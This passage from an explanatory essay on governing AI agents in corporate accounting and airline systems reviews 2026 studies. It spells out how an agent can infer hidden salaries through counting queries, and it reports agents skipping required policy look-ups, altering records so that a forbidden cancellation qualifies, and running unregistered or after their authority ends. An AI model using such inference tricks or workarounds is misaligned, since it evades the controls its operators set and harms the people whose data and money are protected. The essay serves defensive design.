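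Numbers are just as easy to extract this way. Suppose a personnel agent can't read salaries but can count the employees who match a filter. It counts the people called Singh who earn more than €65,535. If there is only one Singh, the count is one or zero, and either result halves the possible range. Finding a salary between €0 and €131,071 to the exact euro takes 17 such counts, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072.

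Removing a field guarantees that its value is absent from that response. A stronger property, called noninterference, would guarantee that changing the hidden value never changes anything the agent can observe. The row counts violate noninterference because a different address would have produced different counts. I think the four rebuilt addresses are a separate problem, because the agent would presumably have made the same guess if the real address had been different. Even noninterference wouldn't have prevented that, so the company would also have to hide the names or the address format.

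A company could forbid agents to filter by hidden fields, but the ban must exempt filters that the policy adds. Otherwise it would also disable rules that use a hidden field to decide which records an agent may see. Even a ban that works would prevent some useful checks. An agent that can't search by bank account, for example, can't check whether a new supplier's account already belongs to somebody else.

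Millstone and colleagues suggest less precise counts, minimum group sizes and a limited budget of queries, but they tested none of these. A minimum group size isn't enough by itself. Suppose the agent may only see counts of five or more. It asks how many people in marketing earn more than €60,000, then asks the same question leaving out Singh. Answers of 12 and 11 are both allowed, and the difference shows that Singh earns more than €60,000. A query budget makes it harder to ask a long series of questions, but it needs a trusted history, as the payment total does. An honest analyst may also run out of queries before finishing a report.

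Hiding records can also cause mistakes. An agent that sees only marketing's invoices might report their total as everything the company owes. A note that some records are missing would prevent this, but Millstone and colleagues point out that the note can reveal that protected data exists. That is harmless for invoices, but it could matter if the hidden records concern a disciplinary investigation.

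### Allowed payments that nobody wanted

The clerk asks the agent to "pay the Northfield bill". The company has open invoices from two suppliers, Northfield Maintenance and Northfield Catering, each for less than €5,000. The agent pays Northfield Catering, but she meant Northfield Maintenance. No rule about her rights could have caught the error, because the system identified her correctly, she had the right to pay either invoice, and the company did owe the caterer the money, though perhaps not for another month.

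An agent can make only authorised calls and still misinterpret a valid instruction, producing a result the person didn't want. Bucci treats this as a failure of interpretation in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. People make the same mistake when they're asked to buy milk and bring home the wrong kind. But a person who notices the ambiguity will often ask, while an agent without a way to ask may carry on and repeat the error many times before anyone notices.

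The accounting software could show the clerk the full supplier name and the purpose of the invoice before it pays. This adds a few seconds to each payment and only works if she reads it. Matching each invoice to a purchase order is a stronger check, but staff then have to create an order for every purchase, however small.

An agent can also reach the right result without checking that its action was allowed. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking, saying she made it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If she was telling the truth, the final record is correct, and the agent passes a test that compares only final records. The same missing check could let another customer cancel after the deadline by lying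 about the date.

To find such cases, they used ToolGuard, the system by Zwerdling and colleagues that turns policy documents into code. The method has four steps:

1. ToolGuard produces a check for each operation that changes a record. The check looks up whatever facts the policy requires, such as the booking date.
2. After an agent has finished a task, the researchers replay the check for every change it made and note which facts the check needs.
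3. They search the agent's earlier tool calls for those facts, accepting any call that would have supplied the same information.
4. If a fact is missing but the final record is correct, the run counts as a near-miss.

They tested six models on 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-Bench, with four attempts at each task. The percentages below include only runs in which the agent changed something.

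| Model | Runs with a change, out of 200 | Near-misses among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% |

Qwen failed 61% of all its runs and often made changes it should not have made, so its low figure doesn't mean it was careful. Across the six models, open policy violations and near-misses had no clear relationship, so a company can't estimate one from the other.

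The exact rates are less certain. The agents skipped the flight-status check most often, and Rabinovich and colleagues had added the tool for that check because the benchmark lacked one. The study also covers only one set of airline rules, and the models it tested are no longer the newest.

Later work finds the same pattern, though. *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that, in successful runs, the agent made 25.4% of airline changes and 47.6% of retail changes without a required look-up. Guiding the agent through the whole workflow lowered these rates to 15.6% and 34.7%. A guard that examined one action at a time did not lower the airline rate.

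In the company's accounts, the corresponding near-miss would be a payment made because the clerk wrote "the goods have arrived" without checking the warehouse record. If the goods did arrive, an auditor who checks only the ledger would find nothing wrong.

These failures are possible partly because the business system in the benchmark accepts changes that its own rules forbid. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the airline's policy document warns twice that the booking software doesn't check the cancellation rules. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of a low-cost agent's failures on these tasks left the records wrong without any error message. They added checks that read the current record before each change, which helped where the software was permissive but added little in a retail system that already enforced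 its rules.

Checks before each change can also block useful work. *NOMOS* (2026) replayed recorded airline runs against a rule that requires the customer's confirmation before a booking. The rule would have blocked five of the six booking calls in runs that the benchmark counted as successful. Six calls is a small sample, and some of the blocks may have been right, since a run can succeed without the required confirmation.

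An agent can also change the facts that a check depends on. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which an agent upgraded a passenger to business class so that the booking would qualify for cancellation. The policy didn't permit this workaround, but the benchmark gave the run full credit. An invoice agent with the right to edit records could similarly change a disputed invoice to "open" and then pay it. The accounting department can prevent this by letting only people resolve disputes, but each dispute would then take longer to resolve.

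Human review can fail in a related way. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance application with five facts that matter to the decision. Several programs summarise it in turn, each reasonably faithful to the previous summary. The last version contains only one of the five facts, and the reviewer approves an application that should have gone to a specialist. A finance manager could wrongly approve an invoice in the same way if a summary shortened "€12,400, disputed in part" to "€12,400". Showing her the original documents solves this, but she then has to do most of the reading that the agent was supposed to save her.

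### Roles that assume human speed

The clerk's role may let her open all 20,000 supplier records because she could need any of them. At two minutes each, reading them all would take her about 667 hours, or four months of full-time work, so the company never set a limit on how many she could read. An agent that makes ten requests a second could fetch them all in 33 minutes.

The accounting department can add such a limit for agents, for example 50 supplier records per task. Someone then has to approve an exception when the agent needs more to prepare the year-end accounts. The right number is hard to set in advance. *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), another report for the foundation, argues that nobody can fully predict which permissions an agent will need. The company therefore has to decide what least privilege allows repeatedly during the work,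 instead of once when it sets up the account.

Bucci's threat model describes several other ways valid delegated authority can go wrong, three of which are easy to imagine in an accounts department.

The first is a combination of rights. While a colleague is on holiday, the clerk may have permission to add suppliers as well as pay them. An agent acting for her could add a fraudulent supplier from an email and pay it €4,900 a minute later. Each right is legitimate, but together they let one person create a payee and send it money. The owner policy could block payments to any supplier that the same person added. The accounting system would need to record who added each supplier, and small teams would sometimes have to wait for a second person.

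Bucci's term "ghost execution" describes an agent that keeps working after its task has lost its purpose. Suppose the clerk tells an agent to pay Northfield's weekly invoices during a renovation. The work finishes in March, but the agent's credentials renew automatically and it pays another invoice in April. To prevent this, the task needs its own end date or a link to the renovation project's status. An end date will sometimes stop a task too early, and a project status helps only if somebody updates it. The accounting system also has to check the current status before each payment. Zagidulin and Caballero found that none of the approaches they compared could communicate a withdrawal of authority without some online check. If the status service is unreachable, the system must either delay the payment or risk paying after the authority has been withdrawn.

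The third problem is a "shadow delegate". The invoice agent might send files to an outside text-scanning service that the clerk never agreed to involve. The service gains no more authority than the agent had, but the company's log may show only the agent. Zagidulin and Caballero advise against forbidding further delegation, because an agent can always relay another program's requests or share its key, so a ban mostly hides the practice. They prefer to let agents delegate a smaller set of rights and to record each step. This takes more work to build, and every recipient has to be able to verify the chain of delegations.

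Bucci also asks what should happen when the person behind an agent can no longer direct it, for instance because of serious illness. The draft proposes that systems estimate the person's capacity to do so from signals such as responsiveness and changes in behaviour, and restrict the agent accordingly. For an employee, I think the company's leave records are a better source. They are less immediate but don't require software that watches staff for signs of impairment. The company could suspend the clerk's agents when she goes on sick leave and have a colleague take over any urgent payments.

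### Errors in the rules and agents outside them

The checkpoint enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. *Agenra* (2026) systematically changed access policies and analysed 67 altered versions, which gives some idea of the effects of small errors.

| Effect of the change | Policies |
|---|---|
| Allowed something it should not have | 5 |
| Blocked legitimate work | 22 |
| Both | 2 |
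| No change in the results examined | 31 |
| Rejected as invalid before use | 7 |

The changes were artificial, so the proportions may not match those of administrators' real mistakes. The seven policies that allowed too much are the more worrying group because such mistakes are easier to miss.

Even the blocked work can be hard to find in advance. A policy can permit every request when tested alone and still break a task that needs several requests in a certain order. Agenra therefore tests whole workflows after each policy change. To do this, a company has to keep an up-to-date list of its important workflows, such as the month-end payment run. Software can then report that a new rule stops the run, but it can't determine whether the accounting department meant to set the maximum at €20,000 or €2,000. A second person from the department should review changes to the maximum, although this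 delays urgent changes.

Some agents never reach the checkpoint. Surapani and colleagues use the term "shadow agent" for an assistant or script that the organisation hasn't registered. An employee might build one with her own login or a shared team key. Its payments then bypass the rules for agents, and the entries may look like a person's ordinary work.

The company can withdraw shared keys and accept software-initiated payments only through the gateway, although it may first have to rebuild older programs that connect directly. Software that uses an employee's own login is harder to deal with, because it can operate the normal web pages and look much like the employee. Surapani and colleagues recommend making registration easy and issuing narrow credentials quickly, so that staff keep to the official route. The company then has more registered agents to manage, and it must give each one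 an owner and remove the agent's access when its job ends.
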